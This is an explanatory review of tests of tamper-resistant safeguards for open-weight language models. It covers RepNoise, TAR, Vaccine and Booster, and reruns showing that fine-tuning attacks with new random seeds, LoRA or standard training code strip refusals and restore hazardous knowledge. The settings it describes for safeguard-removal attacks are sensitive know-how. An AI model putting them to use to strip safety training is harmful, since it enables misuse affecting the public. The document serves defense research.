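# Independent Tests of Tamper-Resistance Claims for Open-Weight Language Models

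## What a tamper-resistance claim says and how it is tested

A safeguard is a property that a developer trains into a language model to prevent misuse, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests or a lack of hazardous knowledge. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives changes to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. It matters for open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, whose weights anyone can download, run and retrain. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) estimates that researchers have proposed dozens of methods for making safeguards hard to remove. Many of these methods come with a durability claim, a published statement that the safeguard survives a stated range of weight changes.

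### Why refusal training fails on open weights

The usual safeguard is refusal training, in which developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, then reward it for the kinds of response that human raters prefer. A company that runs the model on its own servers can add moderation filters, monitoring and access controls. Once the weights are public, those additions no longer apply, so any remaining protection has to be in the weights themselves. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites a series of earlier studies that removed refusals with a few steps of further training or by deleting a small part of the network.

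In May 2026, the Financial Times reported that it had removed the safeguards of Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware (reprinted in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*). The altered model responded on topics that the original had refused to discuss. The article names the technique as abliteration. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) explains that abliteration does not use gradient-based training, so this was not strictly a fine-tuning attack.

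Qi and colleagues call a safeguard durable if changing the weights cannot remove it, or if removing it that way is significantly harder than usual. The second condition covers claims of very different strength, and most disputes over durability are about how much harder removal is and for whom.

### What happens in a fine-tuning attack

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. In a fine-tuning attack the purpose is to remove the safeguard. The training program takes a few examples, called a batch, and measures how poorly the model predicts the desired text. That measurement is the loss. The program then works out, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves all the weights slightly in that direction. One such update is a training step. In its simplest form,

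$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \nabla L(\theta_t; B_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, $B_t$ for the batch, $L$ for the loss and $\eta_t$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. Working optimizers such as AdamW also rescale the move for each weight according to its recent gradients.

A claim that a defense withstood a given number of attack steps means little without the batch size. In *A Few Steps Further*, for example, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) attack models with 9,000 harmful question-answer pairs in batches of eight, so one pass through the data takes 1,125 steps and their three passes take 3,375. With batches of 64, three passes would take only about 420 steps, though the model would process the same amount of text. A full account of the attack budget also includes data and compute.

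The learning rate matters just as much. An attack barely changes the model if the rate is too low and may wreck it if the rate is too high. Zloczower and colleagues repeat each attack at peak rates of 0.00001, 0.00003 and 0.0001. The rate also usually changes during a run. In their schedule, it climbs gradually from zero over 337 warmup steps, then falls along a cosine curve. Warmup keeps the first updates small, which helps when the first gradients are unusually large. Other attackers hold the rate constant.

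The training program normally shuffles the examples, and a number called the random seed determines their order. Two runs with identical settings but different seeds end at different weights, sometimes with very different results. An evaluator who runs an attack once therefore sees only one of a range of possible outcomes.

An attacker can update every weight (full training) or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to a weight matrix. For a square weight matrix with 4,096 rows, full training adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 16 adjusts 131,072, less than one percent as many. LoRA therefore needs less memory, so people with modest hardware can carry out attacks. It also changes which weight updates are possible, so resistance to full training does not imply resistance to LoRA.

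### Refusal and removal

The tests concern two kinds of safeguard, which Hossain and colleagues call refusal-based and ignorance-based. Refusal-based safeguards train the model to decline requests but leave its knowledge in place. Ignorance-based safeguards aim to produce a model that lacks the knowledge.

Developers can try to produce a model that lacks dangerous knowledge in two ways. Data filtering removes chosen material before pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. In unlearning, which comes after pretraining, the developer trains the model to lose the knowledge in a forget set while keeping its performance on a retain set. The two sets can cover closely related subjects, for instance when one holds research on dangerous viruses and the other general biology. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, concede that unlearning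 inherently reduces what a model can do, and that in cybersecurity the loss may hurt defenders as much as attackers.

Li and colleagues argue that removing knowledge from a model still protects after a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals, because the model cannot supply knowledge it lacks. But they had mainly closed models in mind, where the provider applies the unlearning before serving the model to users. They noted that users can put filtered knowledge back by fine-tuning, which anyone who holds the weights can try.

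An attacker can defeat refusal by changing only the model's behavior, because the knowledge is still there. To defeat removal, the attacker has to uncover knowledge that the unlearning only hid, or teach it to the model again from outside material. Qi and colleagues retested two defenses, RepNoise and TAR. Evaluators test RepNoise as a refusal defense, by whether the model answers harmful questions, and the main version of TAR as a removal defense, by whether the model knows the answers to questions on hazardous subjects.

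### What counts as a successful attack

An attacker wants a model that will help with something harmful and is still capable enough to be useful. Zloczower and colleagues define a successful attack as one that meets both conditions, so a model that produces harmful text but has lost its fluency, coherence or usefulness does not count. A defense can therefore succeed by blocking either condition. Some defenses target the second by making harmful fine-tuning also reduce the model's general ability.

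Leaving out the capability measurement can make an attack look much better than it was. When Hossain and colleagues had an automatic search choose attack settings purely for harmfulness, the score of Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with eight billion weights, fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The attack had succeeded by the harmfulness score, but it had badly damaged the model. In their main results, they therefore accept an attack only if the model loses no more than a tenth of its original MMLU-Pro score.

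Evaluators also need to measure the model's general capability before the attack, because the defense may have reduced it. A developer can make any model safe by destroying its capability, and a method that sacrifices much of it for a little resistance is a bad tradeoff even if the resistance is real.

A test also compares the defended model with an undefended one, which is the same model without the defense, attacked in the same way. Suppose the defended model has a harmfulness score of 0.20 after an attack. If the undefended model scores 0.22 after the same attack, the attack was weak and the defense contributed almost nothing. If the undefended model scores 0.80, the defended model's 0.20 is evidence of real resistance, at least to that one attack.

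### The scores and how to read them

The standard test of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues built for more than $200,000. Academics and technical consultants wrote multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. To avoid publishing dangerous material, the writers only tested knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues describe 4,157 questions, but later work uses smaller subsets. *ICCU* (2026) lists 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

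Each WMDP question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. An unlearned model should score near that, and an attack that raises its score back toward the original model's has undone the safeguard. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to assist misuse, but that one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. Qi and colleagues caution that a score at the guessing level does not prove the knowledge is gone, because a model can lose the ability to pick the correct letter and still give the answer in its own words.

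MMLU has the same multiple-choice format as WMDP, but evaluators use it to check that a model's general ability is intact. Its questions cover 57 subjects at levels from elementary to professional (*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, 2020), and guessing again scores 25%. Developers want unlearning to produce a low WMDP score and leave the MMLU score unchanged. After a successful attack, both scores are high. Evaluators often use small samples to save computing time. Hossain and colleagues, for example, used 560 MMLU-Pro questions. A sample of that size has a standard error of about two percentage points, so small drops in capability deserve little weight.

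Tests of refusal instead measure what the model writes when someone asks for something harmful. Much of this work uses *BeaverTails*, a dataset by Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023). Crowdworkers labeled 333,963 question-answer pairs, marking a pair as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, including violence, privacy violation and self-harm. The workers agreed on the safe or unsafe label about 82% of the time, which somewhat limits the precision of any score based on their judgments.

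Rosati and colleagues, who developed RepNoise, trained a classifier on these labels to produce the BeaverTails harmfulness score. The classifier estimates how likely each answer is to be labeled harmful, and the score is the average of these estimates over all the answers (*Representation Noising*, 2024). A score near 0 means the classifier rated almost all the answers as unlikely to be harmful, and a score near 1 means it rated almost all of them as likely to be. The score does not measure whether an answer would be useful to the person asking.

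StrongREJECT was designed to close that gap. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had tried to reproduce a published success rate of 43% for a jailbreak that merely translated requests into Scots Gaelic, and found the model's answers generally vacuous or incoherent. Earlier evaluators had often counted any answer without an explicit refusal as a success. In StrongREJECT a second language model grades each response:

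$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms are ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled to 0 to 1. A response rated 4 for specificity and 3 for persuasiveness gets 0.75 and 0.5, which average to 0.625. A refusal gets 0, and so does an answer with nothing specific or convincing in it. Souly and colleagues compared automatic graders with human ratings of 1,361 responses. Searching for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the errors of their own grader averaged out to about 0.01.

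A high StrongREJECT score reflects some competence as well as willingness, so a low score may mean either that the model refused or that it could no longer write a useful answer. This is another reason to report capability alongside the score. Scores from different research groups are also hard to compare. Undefended Llama models of the same size reached 0.528 in the strongest attack by Zloczower and colleagues and 0.88 in the worst case that Hossain and colleagues found, but the two studies used different model versions, attacks and test questions. The meaningful comparison is between defended and undefended models within one study.

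### Average-case and worst-case claims

Durability claims that sound alike can mean different things. An average-case claim is that ordinary users won't remove a model's refusals by accident, for example when they adapt an open-weight model to answer customers' questions. Such accidents do happen, since fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. A worst-case claim is that no adversary, within stated limits, can remove the safeguard. Qi and colleagues report that most policymakers and developers want both kinds of durability but care chiefly about the worst case, because a single determined attacker is enough when misuse could do critical harm.

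Each claim needs its own statistics. Suppose an evaluator runs ten attacks on an unlearned model, and nine leave its WMDP score at 25% while the tenth restores it to 65%. The mean is 29%, which suggests that the safeguard held, but an attacker will use the tenth attack. Hossain and colleagues therefore try 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of attack and model, and report the most harmful result that stays within their limit on lost capability. They also report averages, as a rough indication of how long an attacker would have to search.

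A worst-case claim need not cover every conceivable attack. Qi and colleagues compare it to the rating of burglary-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating does not cover explosives or longer attacks, and it is useful because buyers know these limits. A comparable claim for a language model would state the kinds of weight change and the attack budget it covers, and the score that counts as failure. Within those limits, the evaluator should look for the best attack available, including adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defense.

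Comparing open-weight models to safes makes the models look somewhat more secure than they are. A safe only has to hold until somebody notices the burglar, but nobody interrupts a person who is retraining a downloaded model, and after a failed attempt that person can go back to the original file. Zloczower and colleagues stress that the attacker also decides how long to train, after the defender has committed to a design and released it. A rating for an open-weight model can measure an attack in steps, data and compute, but there is no guard's response time to compare it with.

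## What the original papers claimed and tested

Rosati and colleagues designed RepNoise for a developer who loses all control over a model once others have its weights. In *Representation Noising*, they call a defense viable if pushing the model past a harmfulness threshold set by the defender would take more training steps than an attacker has the resources to run. They also require that the model keep its general ability, that it remain trainable for harmless tasks, and that the defense hold against harmful examples the defender did not use.

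### How RepNoise works

As a model processes text, each layer passes long lists of numbers, called activations or representations, to the next. Rosati and colleagues build on earlier findings that refusal training teaches a model to bypass its representations of harmful text without removing them. They try to erase the information in those representations. If the activations look like random noise whatever the harmful text is, the later layers have no information from which to build a harmful answer. A survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), describes this as a shift from keeping the model's outputs safe to eliminating usable harmful information inside it.

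The training loss has three parts:

$$L_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The stability term is the ordinary prediction loss on harmless text, which preserves the model's general ability. The noise term measures how far the activations for harmful text are from samples of Gaussian noise. The ascent term is the prediction loss on harmful answers. It enters with a minus sign, so training makes the model worse at predicting them. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the terms. Rosati and colleagues apply the noise and ascent terms at every layer, and they take the logarithm of the ascent term because it can otherwise grow large enough to dominate the others.

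The defender needs each harmful question twice, once with a harmful answer and once with a refusal. The training program masks the words the two versions share, so it scrambles the harmful answer but not the question. For their main model, Rosati and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model with seven billion weights, on 10,000 such pairs from BeaverTails.

Both harmful-text terms were necessary. After the strongest attack in Rosati and colleagues' comparison, the model trained with the full method had a harmfulness score of 0.12, and dropping either term raised the score above 0.70. The early layers mattered most. When the researchers froze the first ten layers during defense training, the model had no resistance, which supports their view that a defense has to reach deep into the network.

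### What RepNoise withstood

The main attacks used 1,000 or 10,000 harmful question-answer pairs for one pass through the data, at peak learning rates of 0.00003, 0.00006 and 0.00008. Rosati and colleagues give a batch size of eight for their experiments, which makes the longer attack 1,250 steps. That attack raised the undefended model's harmfulness score from 0.05 to between 0.72 and 0.74. The same attack raised the RepNoise model's score from 0.05 to 0.12 or 0.13. Training the model on 10,000 additional refusals gave no protection, and it scored about 0.75 after even the weakest attack.

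RepNoise did little damage to the model's measured ability. The model's MMLU score fell from 46% to 45%, and it learned five harmless data-extraction tasks about as well as the original model did. But on 250 harmless questions written to sound dangerous, full compliance fell from 88% to 71%, mostly because the model gave more partial refusals.

In these main tests the defender trained on the same examples as the attacker, which Rosati and colleagues call the best case for the defense. To check whether this mattered, they trained the defense on 5,000 BeaverTails examples and attacked with 5,000 others, and the score stayed at or below 0.12. When they left whole categories of harm, such as violence and privacy violations, out of the defense training and attacked with those, no score exceeded 0.14. So RepNoise did not depend on training with the attacker's exact examples, as long as both sets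 of examples came from the same dataset.

### Where its authors could break it

With 10,000 examples, a learning rate of 0.0003 defeated RepNoise, and the score reached 0.74. That learning rate is less than four times the highest rate in the main results, 0.00008. A second pass through the data at 0.00008 also defeated RepNoise. Rosati and colleagues left these results out of the main comparison to show settings in which other defenses had some success. They stated in a footnote that stronger attacks with a thorough search of settings could succeed, and that nobody should yet treat RepNoise as a comprehensive defense.

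The random seed also made a large difference. With one seed, the model resisted three passes at 0.00008, but with another it failed in one pass at the same rate. Rosati and colleagues used seed 42 for the reported results and gave no average over seeds, citing this sensitivity.

The most damaging result came from a much shorter attack. Rosati and colleagues trained the RepNoise model on 100 questions from HEX-PHI, another collection of harmful questions, for 25 passes in batches of 64, or about 50 steps. The starting learning rate was 0.00002, lower than any in the main results. The model scored 0.74 after this attack, compared with 0.06 after the same attack with 100 BeaverTails examples. Adding 230 other HEX-PHI questions to the defense training lowered the score after the HEX-PHI attack to 0.01. The method could therefore cover the new data once the defender had some of it, but a defender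 cannot know which dataset an attacker will choose.

Protection against harmful questions also did not carry over to toxic text. A model that Rosati and colleagues had defended with BeaverTails had a toxicity score of 0.63 after the weakest attack with toxic continuations, compared with 0.40 for the undefended model. Given all these caveats, the results support a claim of resistance to harmful fine-tuning only for roughly one pass through up to 10,000 examples from a dataset the defender has sampled, at moderate learning rates and with a favorable seed.

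### How TAR trains against simulated attacks

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) includes tampering attacks in the defense training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied it mainly to Llama 3 8B Instruct, to remove knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone build weapons. They assumed an attacker with full access to the weights and limited compute, for example enough for 1,000 to 5,000 steps. They excluded attackers who could use a significant fraction of the original pretraining compute, since they could train their own model.

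TAR has two stages. The first installs an ordinary safeguard called Random Mapping. It assigns every token (a word or a piece of one) a fixed random vector and trains the model to align its activations for hazardous text with those vectors, while a second loss maintains the model's performance on the retain set. This safeguard alone is weak against fine-tuning. In biosecurity, it lowered the WMDP score to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raised the average score back to 59.4%.

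The second stage makes the safeguard harder to remove, by repeating the following cycle 750 times:

1. The training program copies the current weights and attacks the copy for 64 steps, usually with hazardous text.
2. At several points along the attack, it measures how well the safeguard is holding on separate hazardous text. This measurement is the tamper-resistance loss.
3. It works out which change to the attacked weights would lower that loss, and applies the change to the weights as they were before the attack.
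4. In the same update, it adds a correction that preserves general ability.

The third step is an approximation in which Tamirisa and colleagues treat the attack as a fixed displacement of the weights. An exact calculation would have to trace how each change to the starting weights alters every later attack step, which may not be feasible for a large model. Tamirisa and colleagues also reuse one 64-step attack as a set of shorter ones by measuring the loss at intermediate steps.

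The whole objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta); D_{\text{TR}})\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta; D_{\text{retain}})$$

Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the simulated attacks. The retain term combines the usual prediction loss on harmless text with a penalty when the activations on that text differ from those of a reference model. The two $\lambda$ constants set the balance between resistance and general ability. In the biosecurity tests, raising $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ from 1 to 4 lowered the average WMDP score after attack from 40.8% to 31.3%, but it also lowered accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects from 62.5% to 54.9%.

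### Why entropy replaced cross-entropy

An attacker who fine-tunes a model lowers its cross-entropy loss, which for each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Tamirisa and colleagues tried training the model to keep this loss high during a simulated attack, as earlier work had done with smaller models. The model learned to make the loss rise sharply at the start of the attack, but the attacker brought it back down within a few steps. Maximizing cross-entropy can also make training diverge.

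They switched to maximizing entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

A model that puts 99.9% of its probability on one wrong token has a high cross-entropy loss but an entropy close to zero. Entropy is high only when the model spreads its probability across many tokens, and its maximum is about 11.76 for Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Training for high entropy after the attack eventually kept the simulated attacker from making progress at any of the 64 steps.

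The effect lasted well beyond 64 steps in at least one test. In a 1,000-step attack on the biosecurity model, the attacker's loss stopped falling after about 200 steps and never went below 7, which corresponds to a probability of roughly one in 1,100 for the correct token. On a model protected by LLMU, an existing unlearning method, the same attack brought the loss into the range associated with recovered knowledge in under 20 steps. Training against longer simulated attacks also tended to extend the period in which a real attack made no progress. Tamirisa and colleagues tried lengths from 8 to 64 steps and chose 64 as a compromise between resistance and the amount of computing required.

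### The August 2024 claim for TAR

The abstract claimed that attackers "cannot remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", wording that the authors later changed. The evidence was a set of 28 attacks on the biosecurity model and 24 on each of the other two. These are the average WMDP scores for the three versions:

| Subject | Undefended model | TAR before attack | TAR after attacks |
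|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 24.0% | 31.3% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 29.2% | 27.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 26.3% | 29.5% |

In biosecurity, the best rival method averaged 57.2% after the same attacks, so TAR's advantage was large. But TAR also lowered accuracy on MMLU subjects unrelated to each safeguard by 10 to 12 percentage points, from about 68% to between 55% and 58%. The models could still learn harmless material. After 800 steps of training on economics, the biosecurity model's score on economics questions rose from 56.7% to 64.2%, and its WMDP score did not change.

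The phrase "thousands of steps" describes only two of the 28 biosecurity attacks, which ran for 5,000 steps. The other 26 ran for 1,000, as did every attack on the chemistry and cybersecurity models. Most attacks used batches of 64. At that batch size, a 1,000-step attack on TAR processed 64,000 examples, more than six times as many as the longest attack in the main RepNoise results.

The attacks varied the optimizer, schedule and batch size, but the highest learning rate was 0.00004, and only three of the 28 biosecurity attacks had a linear warmup. Twenty of the 28 drew on the same biology collection as the simulated attacks. Four, including both of the 5,000-step attacks, used a separate hazardous dataset that was not used to train the defense. Two trained only on retain data.

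Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that LoRA defeated the biosecurity model in both attacks that used it. The simulated attacks had all updated every weight. If the two LoRA attacks restored the full 70.5%, the other 26 would average about 28%, close to guessing. The average of 31.3% is therefore compatible with strong resistance to most of these attacks and no resistance to LoRA.

Tamirisa and colleagues expected that future work could easily fix the LoRA problem, because they had patched another weakness during development. An attack that alternated between training on retain data and training on hazardous text had broken earlier versions of TAR. After they added a 64-step version of it to the simulated attacks, the score after a 1,000-step version fell from 63.9% to 24.7%, and the average over all 28 attacks fell from 50.2% to 31.3%. This shows that TAR can learn to resist a kind of attack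 that the defender has thought of. But an earlier version was vulnerable to an attack missing from its training, so the result gives only limited reassurance about attacks nobody had tried yet.

The same paper also tests a refusal version of TAR, which had a much weaker result. Its tamper-resistance loss rewards the model for preferring refusals to harmful answers after a simulated attack. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned this model in five ways on 541 conversations in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, making ten passes each time, then measured how often jailbreak prompts succeeded. They succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary refusal-trained model. Before any of this fine-tuning, the TAR version was easier to jailbreak than the ordinary model, at 31.4% against 14.7%. The released version of RepNoise went from 18.8% to 74.5% in the same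 test.

### Defenses for companies that fine-tune on request

*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) came a few months before RepNoise and addressed the case where a company keeps its model on its own servers and fine-tunes it on data that customers upload, some of which may be harmful. Huang, Hu and Liu found that the more harmful data an upload contained, the more fine-tuning on it shifted the model's internal activations for the original safety examples. Their defense adds the most damaging small disturbance to those activations during safety training, so that the model learns to refuse despite it. Finding the disturbance takes an extra pass through the model, which roughly doubles the time for each training step.

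Vaccine changes only the safety training that comes before fine-tuning on a customer's data, so a developer could also apply it to an open-weight model. But the original tests used mostly harmless data. The standard test trained a LoRA adapter on 1,000 examples, 100 of them unsafe, for 20 passes in batches of five, or 4,000 steps. Afterwards, the Vaccine model gave unsafe answers to 48.2% of harmful test prompts, against 55.2% for a model with ordinary safety training. With 200 unsafe examples, the figures were 56.6% and 60.0%. Even with no unsafe examples, the Vaccine model's figure was 42.4%.

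Huang and colleagues claim that Vaccine gives a modest improvement, of up to 9.8 percentage points, when harmful data is mixed into the fine-tuning data. The improvement shrinks as the share of harmful data grows. They respond that a service provider would more easily notice an upload with a high share of harmful data, but nobody screens the data of a person who has downloaded the weights. When Rosati and colleagues attacked Vaccine with 10,000 purely harmful examples, its final score was 0.72 or higher, the same as with no defense.

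Booster comes from the same research group and, like TAR, simulates an attack during safety training, though only for a single step. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, minimize

$$f(w) + \lambda\left(h(w) - h\!\left(w - \alpha\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert}\right)\right)$$

where $f$ is the loss on refusals, $h$ is the loss on harmful answers, and $\alpha$ is the size of the simulated step. The expression in the large brackets is the amount by which one harmful step would reduce the attacker's loss. Keeping it small should slow the attacker down. The authors again mixed unsafe BeaverTails examples into ordinary tasks, such as classifying news or solving arithmetic problems, and the harmful data in the defense training came from the same distribution as the attack data. They report average harmful scores up to 17.26% lower than Vaccine's and 20.08% lower than RepNoise's.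 They knew that other researchers had already broken RepNoise and TAR, in what they called corner cases, and argued that work on such defenses should continue anyway.

*Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (2025), or VAA, observes that harmful fine-tuning makes a model forget some safety examples more readily than others. It sorts the examples into a vulnerable and an invulnerable group and trains the model in a way designed to protect whichever group is doing worse. In the paper's tests, removing the grouping raised the harmful score from 20.00% to 26.42%, with little change in accuracy on the customer's task. Randomly swapping a tenth of the examples between the groups raised the score only to 21.08%, so the sorting need not be exact.

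### Defenses that resist small weight changes or damage the attacked model

SAM-based unlearning applies an idea related to Vaccine to the removal of knowledge. SAM, or sharpness-aware minimization, trains a model toward weights where the loss stays low even after the worst small change to them. In unlearning, the aim is to stop an attacker from recovering the knowledge by retraining on a few examples from the forget set, which moves the weights a short distance.

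SDD, CTRAP and SEAM aim to make the model useless if an attacker overcomes its refusals. SDD, or Self-Degraded Defense, trains the model to answer harmful questions with fluent but irrelevant text, so that removing this behavior also damages its general ability. CTRAP adds a "collapse trap", which is meant to make the model's output break down under harmful fine-tuning while leaving harmless fine-tuning unaffected. SEAM arranges the weights so that updates that lower the loss on harmful data tend to raise it on ordinary data.

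The following table lists the longest attacks in the main tests of RepNoise, TAR and Vaccine, and the kind of attack used in the Booster paper. Step counts for RepNoise, Vaccine and the refusal version of TAR are calculated from the number of examples, passes and batch size. Vaccine has by far the highest count, 50,000 steps in a test on arithmetic problems, but each step used only five examples, and most of those were harmless.

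| Defense | Model | Kind of safeguard | Longest attack tested by its authors | Claimed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | Llama 2 7B Chat | Refusal | 1,250 steps on 10,000 harmful examples | Harmfulness of 0.12–0.13, against 0.72–0.74 undefended |
| TAR, biosecurity | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Removal | 5,000 steps in batches of 64 | WMDP average of 31.3% over 28 attacks, against 70.5% undefended |
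| TAR, chemical security | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Removal | 1,000 steps, mostly in batches of 64 | WMDP average of 27.6% over 24 attacks, against 47.8% undefended |
| TAR, cybersecurity | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Removal | 1,000 steps, mostly in batches of 64 | WMDP average of 29.5% over 24 attacks, against 46.4% undefended |
| TAR, refusal | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Refusal | About 340 steps on 541 harmful conversations | Jailbreak success of 63.9% on average, against 72.5% with ordinary refusal training |
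| Vaccine | Llama 2 7B | Refusal | 50,000 steps on 5,000 mostly harmless examples | Unsafe answers to 65.0% of prompts, against 68.4% with ordinary safety training |
| Booster | Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2 7B | Refusal | Ordinary tasks with unsafe examples mixed in | Average harmful score up to 17.26% below Vaccine's and 20.08% below RepNoise's |

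## Repeating the published attacks with new seeds, training code and schedules

The developers of RepNoise and TAR released their defended models and attack code, so other researchers could rerun the published attacks. Qi and colleagues at Princeton University and Google reran them in a December 2024 study. They chose these two defenses because the developers of each had defined what an attacker may do and what counts as failure. Qi and colleagues kept to those limits. Their attacks changed the weights only by fine-tuning, mostly with the original data, learning rates and attack lengths. They also consulted both groups of developers to confirm that their reimplementations were correct.

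Qi and colleagues attacked the released RepNoise version of Llama 2 7B Chat. Only TAR's biosecurity model was public, so they could not test its chemistry and cybersecurity claims. Tamirisa and colleagues had released that model twice, the second time after removing biology text that had wrongly ended up in the retain data. At their request, Qi and colleagues reported results mainly for the second release.

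### Five runs of the RepNoise attack

Rosati and colleagues turned off shuffling in their attack code, so every run presented the harmful examples in the same order. The test had no randomness either, because the model always output the most probable next token. Anyone who ran the released code unchanged would therefore get the published scores, as Qi and colleagues did.

They then turned shuffling on, changed nothing else, and ran the attack five times with different seeds at each of the three learning rates from the original paper. At 0.00006 and 0.00008, the most harmful of the five runs ended at almost the same score as undefended Llama 2 7B Chat. The published scores also fell within the range of the five runs. So at those two rates, the order of the examples could determine whether the attack failed as badly as Rosati and colleagues had reported or worked almost as well as on an undefended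 model.

Rosati and colleagues had already disclosed one such failure, at a learning rate of 0.00008 with a different seed. The reruns produced failures within a handful of tries, and at 0.00006 as well. Qi and colleagues do not claim that RepNoise failed with the original code at the lowest rate, 0.00003, so it may have held up better against that attack.

The released code also uses batches of four, although the RepNoise paper gives a batch size of eight. One pass through 10,000 examples therefore takes 2,500 steps instead of 1,250.

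### Five runs of the TAR attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues had turned shuffling on, but their code could undo it. Before training, the code passes the data through a library function that prepares it for the hardware. Qi and colleagues found that this function could put the examples back in their stored order or replace the user's random seed with a default one. In either case, changing the seed would not change the order. Qi and colleagues fixed this by shuffling the dataset before passing it to the function.

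They then repeated three of the original attacks five times each. Each attack trained every weight for 1,000 steps on hazardous biology text, at a learning rate of 0.00002. The attacks differed only in batch size and whether they used a short warmup. Before any attack, the defended model scored about 25% on the WMDP biosecurity questions, the level expected from guessing. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the attacks left the score there and the third raised it to about 45%. In the reruns, the best of the five runs for each attack exceeded 60%. The undefended model scores about 70%, so those runs recovered most of the accuracy the defense had removed.

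As with RepNoise, the published figures fell within the range of the new runs. Tamirisa and colleagues reported real results of their attacks, but an attacker who kept trying could carry out much more successful ones.

In *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a master's-level study at MIT, Zhang (2025) attacked TAR with both full training and parameter-efficient methods, the family that includes LoRA, and saw the same inconsistency. She found that TAR made models more resistant than they were without a safeguard, but the same attack succeeded under some initializations (the random starting conditions of a run) and failed under others. Zhang considers this a critical security risk because an attacker needs only one success.

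### How quickly repeated tries add up

If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent try, the probability of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

Suppose an attack on a defended model works one time in five. A single run fails 80% of the time, so an evaluator who runs it once will probably conclude that the defense held. An attacker who runs it five times has about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once ($1 - 0.8^5$). Ten tries raise this to 89%, and 14 to more than 95%.

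The attacker can also easily find the successful run by testing each finished model on a set of questions and keeping the best one. Failed runs use up only computing time, so a defense that makes an attack fail four times out of five multiplies the average computing time per success by five. This gives some protection, but much less than readers would expect from the published scores.

Tamirisa and colleagues intended TAR to withstand an attacker who could train for 1,000 to 5,000 steps. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times. Five runs of 1,000 steps add up to 5,000, so an attacker at the top of that range could have made all five.

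Five failed runs of an attack are weak evidence for a defense, because an attack that works 45% of the time still has a 5% chance of failing all five. To rule out a success rate of 20% or higher with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs 14 runs that all fail, and ruling out a rate of 5% or higher takes 59. That many full attacks would be expensive for large models, and the calculation covers only one choice of attack settings.

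Five runs also give only a rough idea of how often an attack works. If one of the five runs succeeds, the true success rate could be from under 1% to about 72%. The reruns show that attacks with the original settings can defeat both defenses, but they are too few to estimate precisely how many tries an attacker should expect to need.

### The same settings in a standard training program

Rosati et al. and Tamirisa et al. had each written their own program for the attacks. Qi et al. reran the attacks with SFT Trainer, a fine-tuning program from Hugging Face, whose free software much of the field uses. They kept the same starting models, datasets, learning rates and numbers of examples or steps.

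The attacks on RepNoise were more successful and more consistent with the standard trainer than with the original code. The defended model ended up about as vulnerable as undefended Llama 2 7B Chat. With the original code, an attacker needed a favorable order of examples to achieve the same result.

One difference between the two programs is which tokens count toward the loss. The RepNoise attack code counted every token, including the question and the padding added to make all examples in a batch the same length. Suppose an example has a 20-token question and a 60-token answer, and the longest example in its batch has 200 tokens. The program adds 120 padding tokens, so the harmful answer makes up only 30% of the tokens that the attack trains on. Qi and colleagues describe this loss computation as incorrect, and their own version counted only the answer.

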